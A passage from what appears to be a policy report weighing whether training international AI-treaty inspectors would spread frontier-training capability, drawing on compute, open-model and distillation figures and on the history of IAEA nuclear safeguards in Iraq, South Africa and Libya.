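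Such states are a realistic worry. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so many chips belong to others. But a government that hosts a foreign company's data centre would have to seize or rent it before its own engineers could train anything there.

Having the chips has not been enough even for rich companies. Leicht observes that by mid-2026 xAI was renting out its compute to Anthropic and Meta's frontier laboratory was in turmoil. Few people can lead this work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, and cite an estimate by David Luan, then head of an Amazon research laboratory, that fewer than 150 people could be trusted with a giant compute budget to develop a frontier model. A state can try to hire them, but it would bid against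 employers that, by Epoch AI's figures, pay even junior researchers about $350,000 a year. An inspector who returns with half of what these people know could be worth more to the state than any course.

### What the state could learn anyway

Uplift is only the knowledge that inspection adds, and much knowledge about training is already widely available. Scher and colleagues mention that about 4.8 million students have taken Andrew Ng's online course in machine learning. Employees also take knowledge with them when they change companies, and an engineer who has spent years inside a laboratory takes far more than a visiting inspector would. Epoch AI notes moves from OpenAI to the French company Mistral, although people also move in the other direction. Bucknall and colleagues describe a longer-running case, in which Microsoft set up a research laboratory in China in 1998. Its first head went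 on to found a leading Chinese AI company, and in 2015 a team at the laboratory introduced residual networks, a major advance in deep learning.

If the state wants only a capable model, it can download one. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts open models an average of four months behind the best closed models in May 2026, and six to seven months behind on cyber skills in October. *How far behind are open models?* finds a longer lag of eight to ten months on private tests, which developers cannot prepare for as easily. Still, Kimi K2.6, a free download from April 2026, scores slightly above GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index. The 5,000-chip state could spend most of a year on the largest training run that made sense and end up with a worse model than it could have downloaded in an afternoon. The state would not learn how to build the next model by downloading one, but it would have a trained model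 to start from.

A state can also train its model on the answers of someone else's, which is usually called distillation. This partly makes up for the shortage of good data. Epoch AI reports that four billion tokens are enough to pass on much of the reasoning ability of DeepSeek's R1, and that the Chinese company MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from interactions with Anthropic's Claude. Fast Company Middle East describes an allegation that one actor prompted Google's Gemini more than 100,000 times for this purpose. Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold across a broad range of abilities. It works less well for much smaller models, and the state would probably still have to build practice tasks and run its own reinforcement learning.

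Secret methods also leak, but more slowly. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release and with little public information. After OpenAI showed that a model could be trained to reason at length, several competitors followed within months, sometimes with much less compute. Rivals who know only that something works still have a better idea of where to look. Theft would be faster, and a thief who copied a developer's whole code base would get more than any inspector could on a supervised visit.

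Epoch AI doubts that all these channels together make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute. That supports the view that chips are the main limit. It also means that a secret an inspector learns is most useful in the months before others rediscover it.

### AI agents as a substitute for staff

The newest rival channel is AI that does the work of researchers. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, because Claude wrote much of it, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Besides coding ability, a new entrant also lacks people who know which experiment to try next.

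*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured that skill separately. The model under test proposed an experiment, a fixed coding agent ran it on one H100 and reported the result, and the model then chose the next experiment, until it had used 40 hours of chip time. The eight research problems covered subjects such as choosing training data and fine-tuning. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best human attempt at each problem was the baseline. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as compute-efficient as the baseline, with a wide margin of error (1.15 to 4.37), and cost $282 per attempt against $9,123 for the humans. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

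A government can therefore rent part of the expertise that premise 3 concerns. The problems were tidier than real frontier work, since each used a single chip and came with a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, the efficiency of two older models fell by roughly half. They also sorted 540 of the models' final submissions by originality, and none contained a component that was new to the literature, nor did the human experts produce one. The agents are good at applying and combining known methods, so they reduce the uplift from general skill but barely change the uplift from secrets.

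Renting also carries a risk, because the owner can cut off access. If downloadable models lag by four to seven months in this skill too, and the three-month doubling holds, the best of them would be about half to nine-tenths as efficient as the best human experts. This rough extrapolation suggests that a state cut off from American models would still have a competent substitute for some of the researchers it lacks.

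All these comparisons describe a world without an agreement. A treaty that halted frontier training would also stop the supply of better models to download and copy. If it restricted publication too, states could learn even less without inspections, while inspectors would still see whatever advanced work remained legal. The knowledge gained from an inspection would then help a state more than the same knowledge would today.

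### Would it be bad if more states could do it?

Premise 4 is that each additional state able to train frontier models is a harm. The most thorough case for it is in MIRI's draft, where Scher and colleagues argue that anyone, anywhere, who prematurely builds artificial superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) endangers everyone. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without binding the others, the next developer would probably need only a couple of years to catch up, and more states able to train frontier models would mean more potential developers.

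The draft would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. The 5,000 chips would pass the 10^24 limit in under six days. Any cluster larger than 16 H100s or their equivalent would have to be in a monitored facility.

Limits on compute alone would not last, which is why the draft restricts research too. If training efficiency triples each year, a run that needs 10^27 FLOP today would need about 3.7 × 10^25 in three years, and the 5,000-chip state could complete it in about seven months. Its shortage of chips protects others only until training methods improve, but people who have learned to train models keep that ability. This is the best argument for taking premise 3 seriously even where the uplift is small now.

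Article VIII covers research into making general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, spreading training over unmonitored sites, and improving AI chips. An international body would class each restricted activity as either "controlled", meaning governments must monitor it, or "banned", meaning members could not fund, host, publish or teach it. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal. Under Article IX, officials could interview researchers who had worked on restricted subjects and track their employment, and American and Chinese auditors could sit inside high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because so few people do frontier research, but they also call it regrettable and normally a bad idea.

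These rules create a problem for training inspectors, because Article VIII contains no exception for teaching banned methods to the people who must recognise them. The draft partly avoids the need for such teaching by suggesting a list of approved methods for medium-sized runs, so that an inspector could flag anything unfamiliar without understanding it. The auditors and interviewers could not rely on such a list. The draft gives their work chiefly to the United States and China rather than spreading it among many states, and other members would have to accept what the two powers found.

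This argument is more persuasive the greater the danger. Scher and colleagues base their case on a chance of human extinction of around 10 per cent, and someone who put it at one in a million would not accept tracking researchers' jobs. More ordinary harms are also a reason to limit spread. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that GLM 5.3, a freely downloadable Chinese model, could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each before users received the update. But no limit on inspectors' education would have prevented this, because the capability spread through a download.

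The opposing argument is that concentrated capability is itself dangerous. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to temporarily shut down Anthropic's Fable 5, then the leading model. Leicht writes that its reasons were domestic, and that allies lost access as a side effect nobody in Washington had seriously considered. If frontier systems bring a decisive economic and military advantage, countries without them depend on the goodwill of countries that have them. Scher and colleagues partly agree. They warn that, on the present course, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in existence, but argue that a halt prevents anyone from getting that far.

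Their reply covers future systems better than present ones, since the countries that lead when the halt begins would keep their lead and also run the agreement. Spreading inspectors' skills would do little to correct that imbalance. A state with 5,000 chips has too little computing power to counterbalance the United States, just as it has too little to build a dangerous model quickly. Only something like Leicht's $500 billion project could provide a counterbalance, and in an interview summarised by Reed, Leicht expected the price to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay. Inspection skills would let a small state tell whether powerful states are complying with the agreement, without having to train a model itself.

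States without frontier developers also claim a share in the technology on grounds of fairness. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) makes a more practical case for "sovereign AI" strategies, which would let countries influence, develop and deploy AI in their own interests. The usual answer is that these states need to use AI more than they need to be able to make it. The Austrian institute oiip argues that countries other than the United States and China can get strategically sufficient AI without building frontier models, and Leicht's *Import Imperatives* advises middle powers to negotiate for access instead.

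The Fable 5 episode weakens that answer, because another government can revoke access. Weights that a state holds on its own machines are harder to take away, and under a halt they would not fall behind as they do now. A treaty could offer such weights to members in return for giving up frontier training. Governments would have to choose the models carefully, given what GLM 5.3 did with Firefox, but the offer would meet much of the claim to a share without teaching anyone how to do a frontier training run.

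## Did nuclear training and safeguards work help states towards a bomb?

No state has yet trained many AI inspectors, so the closest evidence on what trainees do with such knowledge when they go home comes from nuclear training and inspection. Governments have taught foreign scientists to build and run reactors since the 1950s. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has both promoted nuclear technology and inspected it as part of its safeguards, a system of declarations, measurements and visits meant to reveal whether a state is diverting nuclear material to weapons.

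A state might learn from nuclear training and safeguards work how to use the technology, how to inspect it, or how inspectors work and what they tend to miss. There is plenty of evidence on the first, but it is disputed. We have little on the other two, even though inspection is what an AI treaty would teach.

### Training in nuclear technology

Much of the early teaching came from Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 proposal to share civilian nuclear technology. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) tested whether this kind of sharing also spread weapons, using more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements that pairs of states signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received peaceful help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to finish one, especially if they also faced security threats. Fuhrmann found this even for help that is often considered harmless,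 such as training nuclear scientists, and added short case studies of India and Pakistan.

Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow reached a similar conclusion in 2014 about the IAEA's own technical aid. According to the literature review in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017), they found that states were more likely to pursue or acquire weapons if they had received such aid for the nuclear fuel cycle, which can include enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel. An AI treaty might well copy this arrangement by offering poorer members technical help as a reward for accepting inspection.

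Both findings are hard to interpret because a government that wants a bomb has good reason to ask for help with reactors. Suppose that 20 of 100 states secretly want a weapon, and that 15 of them sign cooperation agreements, as do 25 of the other 80. If the help makes no difference and only those 20 states start weapons programmes, 15 of the 40 signatories (38 per cent) will have one, compared with 5 of the 60 other states (8 per cent). Analysts can allow for visible motives, such as a hostile neighbour, but they have no data set of governments' private intentions.

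Iraq seems to have been a state of this kind. *Iraq's Reconstitution of Its Nuclear Weapons Program* (Albright and Hamza, 1998) reports that in the 1970s Iraq set out to buy a complete fuel cycle abroad, with training in the supplier countries, in order to make plutonium for a bomb. Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist whose reliability is disputed, says he wrote the plan himself. If this account is right, Iraq wanted a weapon before it got the help. The help may still have brought Iraq closer to a weapon, but a correlation cannot show by how much.

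Miller checked whether countries started their nuclear energy programme or their weapons programme first. A country counted as having an energy programme if it had a power reactor running or under construction. Twenty-eight countries had an energy programme at some time between 1945 and 2009 and never pursued a weapon. Seventeen countries pursued a weapon from 1954 onwards, and ten of them had an energy programme at the same time. But the energy programme came first in only five (Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan), and only Argentina had a reactor running when it began pursuing a weapon. Countries with energy programmes were not significantly more likely to seek weapons, and those that sought them were not significantly more likely to succeed.

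Miller and Fuhrmann could both be right, because Miller's table of power reactors leaves out much of the help that Fuhrmann's agreements cover, including training. Iraq and Israel are two of Miller's seven countries without an energy programme, yet Iraq had bought a research reactor from France and a radiochemical laboratory from Italy, and France helped Israel build its reactor. With only 17 countries seeking weapons, a moderate effect could also fail to reach statistical significance.

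Miller accepts that an energy programme makes a state more technically able to build a bomb, the nuclear equivalent of Premise 3. But Miller argues that a reactor programme also gives foreign intelligence agencies suppliers to question and sites to watch, and gives the state something to lose if others impose sanctions. When Miller was writing, 31 countries had nuclear energy programmes, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. Miller credits much of this restraint to governments that feared reactors would spread weapons and attached conditions to their exports. This counts against Premise 4, because a state can become more capable without becoming more dangerous if others have arranged to monitor it.

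Hymans (2011) goes further and argues that civil nuclear cooperation may often hamper a developing country's capacity to make weapons. Training abroad can also backfire. Hamza testified that an Iraqi institute sent ten students to the University of Arizona to study lasers and none came back. A state that sends its few good machine-learning engineers to an inspectorate in Geneva or Vienna may lose them in the same way.

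### What people learn by watching

Scientists who return home after training abroad can matter a great deal. In *Learning to build the bomb*, Carrigan (2007) found that almost every successful nuclear state sent scientists abroad for training early on and then brought them home, and that these states hardly ever recruited foreigners for significant work. Argonne National Laboratory in the United States trained five South African laboratory heads, at least one of whom later ran South Africa's Atomic Energy Board. Most of what South Africans learned abroad concerned peaceful technology. But Carrigan started from the states that succeeded or came close, so we can't tell from this pattern how many others sent students abroad and never built a weapon.

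Some of what these scientists brought home was tacit knowledge, skill that people learn by doing or by working beside experts and that documents do not fully convey. The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi argue in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a 1995 newspaper summary of their research, that designing nuclear weapons depends so heavily on tacit knowledge that the ability could be lost once the designers are gone.

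Their best evidence is how badly very good physicists underestimated the job. MacKenzie recounts in *Knowing Machines* that the first plans for Los Alamos, the American wartime bomb laboratory, provided for 18 physicists, 20 assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. The idea of the bomb was essentially complete by early 1943, but building one that worked took a huge amount of engineering, much of it in fields the physicists barely knew.

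Copying the American bomb was slow too. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the design. Soviet scientists had Stalin's full backing but took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to build the original. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that making plutonium in a country ruined by war was a massive effort in itself, so only part of the delay reflects missing skill.

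Britain is a clearer case in one respect, because several of its scientists had worked on the American bomb and did not have to rely on papers. Britain still took longer to build a bomb than the original project had. Los Alamos had divided the work among many specialists, so the few who returned to Britain could not have known all of it.

An inspector of AI training would be in a weaker position than those British scientists, who had done the work themselves, because inspectors mostly watch others do it. Even re-running samples of declared training gives inspectors practice only on short, prepared segments.

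But some knowledge that documents leave out can be learned without practice. Carrigan describes how Iran's centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, kept failing even though the country had plenty of information on how to build them. Its engineers eventually found that technicians were assembling the parts with bare hands and leaving traces of sweat that unbalanced the machines. Gloves solved the problem, and any visitor to a working plant could have quickly noticed that technicians wore them.

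Training an AI model must involve many details like this, such as which warning sign makes the engineers stop a run, or which published method they have quietly dropped. A visiting inspector can easily pick up small, unwritten facts of this kind, but can hardly pick up the engineers' skill. The history of weapons design is reassuring only about the risk of inspectors acquiring skill.

### Training in inspection

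None of these works documents a state that gained weapons capability through its nationals' work as inspectors. This is weak evidence that it never happened, because none of the works was written to find such a case, and a government that had learned this way would be unlikely to disclose it.

Iraq offers a somewhat better test, because we have a detailed account of where its weapons programme got its information. *Iraq's Efforts to Acquire Information about Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Related Technologies* (Albright and O'Neill, 1999) is based on a draft report by Hamza and three interviews with him. It lists many channels, including students, embassy staff, visiting scientists, paid informers, conferences, bookshops and the companies that sold Iraq equipment, but it does not list work as an inspector. In 1984, for example, an Iraqi agent borrowed a student's card at the University of Wisconsin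 and photocopied more than 300 documents in the library.

Iraq did use the IAEA to find documents. It compiled lists from the agency's literature database and other catalogues, then bought many of the documents through front companies in Europe rather than ordering them directly. Anyone who went through the IAEA "might get asked questions", Hamza said in a remark that O'Neill quotes in a later paper with the same title. If Iraq was afraid to request an unclassified report from the agency, it had even more reason not to have an inspector, who works among foreign colleagues, ask about weapons.

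Another explanation is that safeguards inspectors spend their time accounting for nuclear material, much of it at civilian plants, which teaches them little about weapon design. A state that wanted to learn had better ways to do so, often with the supplier's approval.

The comparison therefore supports the lighter kinds of AI inspection, such as counting chips and reading power meters, which resemble nuclear material accounting. It gives little reassurance about reviewing a developer's code, because the nuclear equivalent would be reading bomb designs, which ordinary safeguards work does not require.

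### Knowing how inspections work

Inspection knowledge can also help a state hide a weapons programme, even if it does nothing to help build one. In 1980 the IAEA published the findings of a large study, the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation. In a November 2002 newspaper article, *Saddam Conceals Weapons Well*, Hamza claimed that the study explained the telltale signs of a weapons programme. He wrote that Iraq had it translated into Arabic and required every department head to read it as a guide to misleading inspectors.

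The claim is plausible, since someone who learns what inspectors look for also learns what to conceal. But it rests on Hamza's word, and Albright and O'Neill, who worked with him at the Institute for Science and International Security, had serious doubts about his evidence. They found a report they had commissioned from him deficient in several ways. They also found inconsistencies in his interviews. For example, he played down the value of old American bomb-project documents in the draft report, but described in the interviews how those documents had solved particular problems. He did not respond when they asked about the inconsistencies.

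Two smaller details add to the doubt. Hamza credited an American handbook with helping Iraq build a test bunker, but when the institute obtained what it thought was the book, it did not find the information there. He also reported an Iraqi attempt to gather information at the University of Virginia, but a footnote says he had learned about it from Albright, his interviewer.

Hamza's account of his own role also varies. The 2002 article introduces him as the former head of Saddam Hussein's nuclear weapons programme, while Albright and O'Neill describe him as head of weaponisation, the work on the explosive device. The article appeared four months before the invasion of Iraq, and the search that followed found no revived nuclear weapons programme. That does not disprove a story about a book from 1980, but it is a reason to treat it as an allegation.

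Better-supported evidence suggests that Iraq's main concealment did not require studying inspectors. After Israel bombed its French-built reactor in 1981, Iraq acquired enrichment technology largely without the outside world noticing. Miller points out that American intelligence had expected Iraq to take the reactor route and was watching for that. Iraq's enrichment work stayed hidden because few people were looking for it, and the AI equivalent would be a hidden data centre.

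The dilemma's four premises leave out this kind of harm because they concern a state that learns to train models. Knowledge of inspection methods helps a state hide training runs it can already carry out. A country with 5,000 chips gains little from knowing what sets off a power-meter alarm, since it has no frontier run to hide. The United States and China would gain most, and any serious agreement would have to let both into the inspectorate. Teaching fewer small states to inspect would therefore not reduce this harm.

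### From uranium to chips

However much a state learns, it also needs materials to build a bomb. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in a CIA journal, Dennis gives an incomplete list of what a new nuclear power needs: first enriched uranium or plutonium, then specialists, computing power, money and an organisation that can manage a vast construction project. A list for frontier AI would start with chips but otherwise be much the same.

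When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, its nuclear weapons programme was nearly two decades old and had many of the things a bomb requires, but it still could not produce weapons-grade uranium. In 1998, after inspectors had dismantled the programme, Albright and Hamza estimated that Iraq's scientists could build a device within two to twelve months if somebody supplied the fissile material. They concluded that keeping this material from Iraq had to remain the priority. A state with trained AI inspectors but few chips is in a similar position, so it makes sense to prioritise keeping chips from it.

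Chips limit AI training less reliably than fissile material limits bomb-making, however. A state can rent chips, which it cannot do with plutonium, and better methods reduce the number of chips needed faster than they ever reduced the amount of uranium needed. An American weapons designer quoted by MacKenzie described a "remarkable 100-fold increase" in the efficiency of fission weapons since 1945, mainly through a single technique. That increase took decades. At Epoch AI's estimate of a threefold gain each year, AI training methods will become 100 times more efficient in a little over four years. The two kinds of efficiency are not the same, but a treaty that relies on scarce hardware will need revising much sooner for AI than for nuclear weapons.

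Miller's political restraints would also apply only partly to AI. In 1978 the United States began to refuse nuclear exports to any country that did not accept safeguards on all its nuclear facilities, and the main supplier countries adopted the same rule in 1992. Chip-exporting countries could impose a similar condition, and they would have more leverage at the point of sale because so few companies make advanced chips. Their leverage would weaken after the sale, because a chip keeps working for years after the supplier cuts off the buyer, whereas a reactor needs fresh fuel.

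Because AI research moves quickly, a leaked training method would go out of date much sooner than nuclear knowledge, which can stay useful for decades. When Iraq built its enrichment plants in the 1980s, it still found help in American documents from the 1940s. But AI code reviewers would need regular retraining, which would also give their home state a steady supply of recent methods.

Practice is also easier to get in AI. Nuclear weapons designers had to check their computer models against test explosions, and they thought a prediction pretty good if the measured energy came within 25 per cent of it. MacKenzie and Spinardi reported that even a million lines of code had not replaced the designers' judgement, and that the United States had no more than a few dozen fully experienced designers. Frontier AI also depends on a small number of people, but an engineer can try an idea on one chip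 and see the result the same day. Small experiments do not teach everything about large runs, but the slow Soviet and British copies probably overstate how much tacit knowledge protects an AI developer.

Secrecy is weaker in AI as well. Governments classify the details of nuclear weapons, vet the people who see them and can imprison anyone who discloses them. Most of the information an AI inspector might be tempted to take belongs to companies, which protect it mainly through contracts and their own security.

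Iraq's record suggests that company secrets are easier to obtain than classified reports. Hamza thought that a few of the reports Iraq obtained were classified American ones, but he could give no concrete example of one he had helped to get. He was much more specific about companies, which supplied manuals, proprietary documents and advice along with their machines. Iraq needed this help because it could buy equipment more easily than it could install and maintain it. Albright and O'Neill recommended "high walls" around the most important information, and export laws that covered conversations at companies as well as shipments from them. An AI inspection would consist largely of such conversations, and the host would have to answer the inspectors' questions.

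## How do nuclear safeguards handle sensitive information?

Nuclear inspectors have been visiting secretive companies and wary governments for decades, so the IAEA has had to decide what its staff may learn and whom they may tell. Its main protection is that most inspectors don't need to know about weapons to do their jobs. Staff also have a legal duty of secrecy. In the few cases where inspectors had to deal with bomb designs, the IAEA relied on specialists from states that already had nuclear weapons.

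### Counting uranium

The IAEA, in *The Agency's Safeguards System* (1968), set out rules for inspecting particular plants and stocks of material. Most states now follow a later model agreement from 1972, INFCIRC/153, which covers all the nuclear material in a country's peaceful activities. Inspectors try to detect in time whether a state has diverted a significant quantity of that material, and their main method is accounting. They treat a plant, or part of one, as an area with its own books, and calculate:

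Material unaccounted for = book inventory − physical inventory

The book inventory is the last physical count, plus what has come in since, minus what has gone out. Suppose a fuel plant held 1,000 kilograms of uranium at the last count, then received 600 and shipped 580. Its books should show 1,020. If the inspectors count 1,017, 3 kilograms are unaccounted for, and they report that figure along with the accuracy of the measurements. If the measurements are accurate to within 5 kilograms, a gap of 3 is within the measurement error, but a gap of 40 would need explaining.

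Inspectors can do all of this without knowing how to build a bomb. The amount of missing uranium that should raise concern depends on what a bomb requires, but weapons experts can set that threshold once and give it to everyone else.

INFCIRC/153 also limits what inspectors can learn. On routine visits they may go only to agreed measuring points and read agreed records, and routine inspection of a reactor is limited to 50 person-days a year. They may not operate the plant or direct its staff, and must ask the operator if they need something done. They therefore gain little of the tacit knowledge that comes from doing the work. An AI inspector who personally re-ran part of a training job would be doing something that nuclear inspectors may not do, although a treaty could have the developer's staff re-run it at the inspector's request.

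A state can also ask for a separate accounting area around a commercially sensitive step in its process. Inspectors then measure what enters and leaves the area without studying the step itself.

Protecting secrets in this way sometimes leaves a gap in inspections. Under paragraph 14, a state may take material out of safeguards for a military use that its treaties allow, such as fuelling a submarine. The IAEA has to agree to the practical arrangements, but its agreement "shall not involve any approval or classified knowledge of the military activity". The submarine's design stays secret, but the IAEA cannot inspect the material while the submarine is using it.

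The IAEA can teach the ordinary job to almost anyone because it is so harmless. The agency's Statute puts competence first in hiring but also requires it to recruit as widely around the world as it can. Robert Kelley, an American weapons engineer who twice served as a director of the IAEA's inspections in Iraq, writes in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) that the inspectors typically include nationals of more than 100 states without nuclear weapons. New inspectors train for three to four months. Their employment is usually limited to seven years, with many exceptions, and those who go home can bring the same bookkeeping to their national authorities.

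### Duties of secrecy

Inspectors still learn some things that companies want to keep secret. Under Article VII of the Statute, staff "shall not disclose any industrial secret or other confidential information" they come across in their work. Paragraph 5 of INFCIRC/153 extends the duty to the IAEA as a whole, which must "take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets". The IAEA may share specific information with its staff and its Board of Governors, a group of member states that oversees the agency, but only as far as the work requires. Under paragraph 8, it may ask only for "the minimum amount of information and data" it needs. If a state considers a plant's design information especially sensitive, inspectors have to read it on the state's premises and leave it there.

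The Additional Protocol, a voluntary extension from 1997, requires participating states to disclose much more. They must describe their research on the nuclear fuel cycle, even if it uses no nuclear material, and their fuel cycle plans for the next ten years. Under Article 15, the IAEA must maintain "a stringent regime" to protect this information, with secrecy terms in staff contracts and procedures for dealing with breaches. The Board approves the regime and reviews it periodically.

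These rules restrict what inspectors tell others, but inspectors still remember what they have learned. Kelley adds that IAEA employees do not undergo formal vetting or hold security clearances. The system therefore depends heavily on most of them never learning anything very dangerous.

Secrecy rules can also protect the inspected state from embarrassment. In 2021 an Iranian nuclear spokesman, Behrouz Kamalvandi, cited Article VII when he complained that IAEA reports on Iran were too detailed, according to Iran's state news agency (IRNA 2021). His argument is weak for details given to the Board, which is allowed to receive them. But the rules do not define how much detail the work requires, so a state with something to hide can always say that the IAEA has reported too much.

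A state can also object to a particular inspector. Under INFCIRC/153, the IAEA tells the state each candidate's name, nationality and qualifications, and can appoint only people the state accepts. Under the Additional Protocol, a state accepts a candidate if it doesn't object within three months. A state can later ask the IAEA to withdraw an inspector under either text, and neither requires a reason. If a state's repeated refusals impede inspections, the Board can take up the matter.

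This right would appeal to an AI developer worried about spies, but it could backfire. If the United States and China each refused the other's nationals, the remaining candidates would come mostly from countries with no frontier developer. Those inspectors would on average know less about large training runs, and their governments would have more to gain from what they learned.

The strictest limits come from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Article I bars them from helping any other state make nuclear weapons. Article II bars the other members from making such weapons or seeking or accepting help to make them. If the IAEA showed a working bomb design to a Brazilian inspector, Brazil and whichever of the five had supplied the design could both be in breach. Kelley concludes that inspectors who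 handle weapon information have to come from the five. He also thinks the IAEA's Statute forbids it to spread weapon designs, although the wording is more general and requires the agency to try to ensure that its help does not serve any military purpose.

### When inspectors had to look at weapons

In 1993 South Africa announced that it had secretly built nuclear weapons and then dismantled them, and it invited the IAEA to check. Kelley was the only vetted weapons engineer on the agency's payroll. The weapons side of the investigation took about 30 person-days in the field, while reconciling the uranium figures took hundreds. South Africa excluded two subjects in advance: its foreign suppliers, who might have faced prosecution for breaking sanctions, and the military systems that would have delivered the bombs. Kelley thinks neither restriction hindered the work. However, he was judging his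 own investigation, and South Africa had already destroyed the weapons and most of the records.

Inspecting Iraq took far more people. After its defeat in 1991, Iraq lost the right to object to inspectors of any nationality, but it still hid as much as it could. Kelley estimates that the IAEA's Iraq team spent about 3,000 person-days in the field between 1991 and 1995. The agency's own staff handled the uranium. It borrowed weapons experts from a few governments, above all from American nuclear laboratories. Its centrifuge experts came mainly from the United States and from Britain, Germany and the Netherlands, which jointly owned the enrichment company Urenco.

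In 1991 the IAEA had no centrifuge experts of its own. By the time it inspected Libya in 2004, it could field a team of them, which Kelley attributes to its experience in Iraq. This is the clearest sign in the nuclear record that inspection can build expertise in a sensitive technology. However, the expertise developed inside the inspectorate, and Kelley does not describe any government gaining from it. Recognising centrifuge parts is also much easier than making centrifuges that work.

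In December 2003, Libya revealed that it had drawings for a nuclear device, which had come from Pakistan along with help on centrifuges. The IAEA sent Kelley and a French inspector, both cleared by their own governments to see classified information. They had one day with the drawings. From these they made a list of the machine tools, explosives and other equipment Libya would have needed, then visited about 20 sites to look for them. The items on the list were fairly ordinary, and in principle colleagues who had never seen the drawings could have used it, though it would still have revealed something about the design.

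The drawings then went to the United States and Britain, although they still belong to the IAEA. The agency's head had first wanted to destroy them in Libya but accepted that they were evidence. Nobody wanted them in Vienna, because the IAEA had no secure procedures for keeping them. The two inspectors could not publicly confirm or deny that the design was accurate. They said that the parts were consistent with a type of nuclear weapon and that the IAEA could not determine whether it would explode. Other governments therefore had to rely on two inspectors who were not allowed to share their full assessment.

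### Who could read Iraq's declaration

Iraq's declaration of its weapons programmes in December 2002 showed how this kind of dependence looks to the dependent states. The new account ran to 12,000 pages, according to UN News' *Security Council decides to release Iraqi arms declaration to some members* (2002). The Security Council had just agreed that UN and IAEA experts would first screen it for anything that might help other countries build weapons, its president told reporters in a United Nations statement on 6 December. Two days later, the president announced that members "with the expertise to assess the risks of proliferation" could see it at once, according to the United Nations' *Press Statement on Iraq by Security Council President* (2002). UN officials explained that only the five permanent members, which are also the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, had such expertise (Lawrence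 Journal-World's *U.S. to get uncensored copy of Iraq declaration*).

The ten elected members were annoyed, and Syria's ambassador, Mikhail Wehbe, told reporters that the decision contradicted "every kind of logic" by which the Council had worked, according to Dawn's *US action angers UNSC members*. Dawn also reported that the United States took the unedited text to Washington and made copies for the other four permanent members, while the ten received an edited version more than a week later. The IAEA described its cuts to the nuclear part as minimal, though they included anything that would serve as a "shopping list" of sensitive equipment or a guide to where to buy it. This description may well have been fair, but the ten could not check it without seeing the deleted material.

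When the Council met in private to discuss the declaration, the British ambassador had "no doubt" that Iraq had left things out. Wehbe attended but took no part, because the elected members did not have the full text and could not evaluate it (UN News' *Security Council decides to hold further talks on Iraqi arms dossier* (2002)). Syria was friendlier to Iraq than Britain was and might have objected anyway. Still, two-thirds of the Council's members had to discuss the evidence without seeing all of it, as the Council moved towards a decision about war.

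Having the full text did not guarantee a correct conclusion. Two of the five, the United States and Britain, invaded Iraq in March 2003, partly on the claim that it had restarted its nuclear programme. The IAEA's Iraq team had found no sign of this, and Kelley notes that a large American search after the invasion confirmed virtually all of the team's findings. Washington had said that aluminium tubes Iraq tried to import were for centrifuges. The inspectors went to the trading company, read its tenders and found that the specifications exactly matched the casing of an Italian rocket. An auditor could have found the file, but only someone who understood centrifuges could judge that the tubes were wrong for them.

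Three years later, the United States itself published some of the material that the five had kept from everyone else. In March 2006 its government set up a website of documents captured in Iraq. It closed the site that November after experts warned that it contained a guide to building a bomb (Physics Today's *U.S. shuts Web site said to reveal nuclear guide* (2006)). The week before, IAEA officials had privately protested to the American ambassador because they feared the papers could help states such as Iran, according to *U.S. Reveals WMD Secrets* (2006), which summarizes the *New York Times* report that led to the closure. Kelley identifies the material as unedited parts of a 1996 draft of Iraq's nuclear declaration, but he dates its release to 2003, which does not fit the press reports.

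It is unclear how many people copied the pages or whether anyone learned much from them. The Federation of American Scientists, in *NY Times Story Leads to Shutdown of Iraqi Document Site*, pointed out that detailed weapon blueprints were already public and that officials had reviewed the documents and cleared them for release. The officials may have been careless, or they may not have known enough about bombs to recognise what they were reading. If so, confining design knowledge to a few people has the side effect of leaving everyone else who handles the files less able to tell which pages are dangerous. An AI inspector trained only as an accountant might similarly pass on a log without realising that it revealed a new training method.

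### Spreading one skill and confining the other

The rules and the three cases follow a common principle that appears in none of the treaties. The IAEA teaches accounting to people from almost anywhere but leaves design knowledge with states that already have it. In the dilemma's terms, a very large number of states can safely learn accounting, but only about five can safely learn weapon design. States will trust this arrangement only if most of them are content to judge the accounts and leave the designs to others.

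There is a good case for this principle. Safeguards provide most of their assurance through accounting, and in two of the three countries the weapons questions required at most two people and about a month of fieldwork. All three countries eventually returned to ordinary safeguards. For centrifuges, the principle also depended on what a state knew rather than on whether it had nuclear weapons. Germany and the Netherlands had none, but they already enriched uranium, so their experts could inspect Iraq's machines without learning a new technology.

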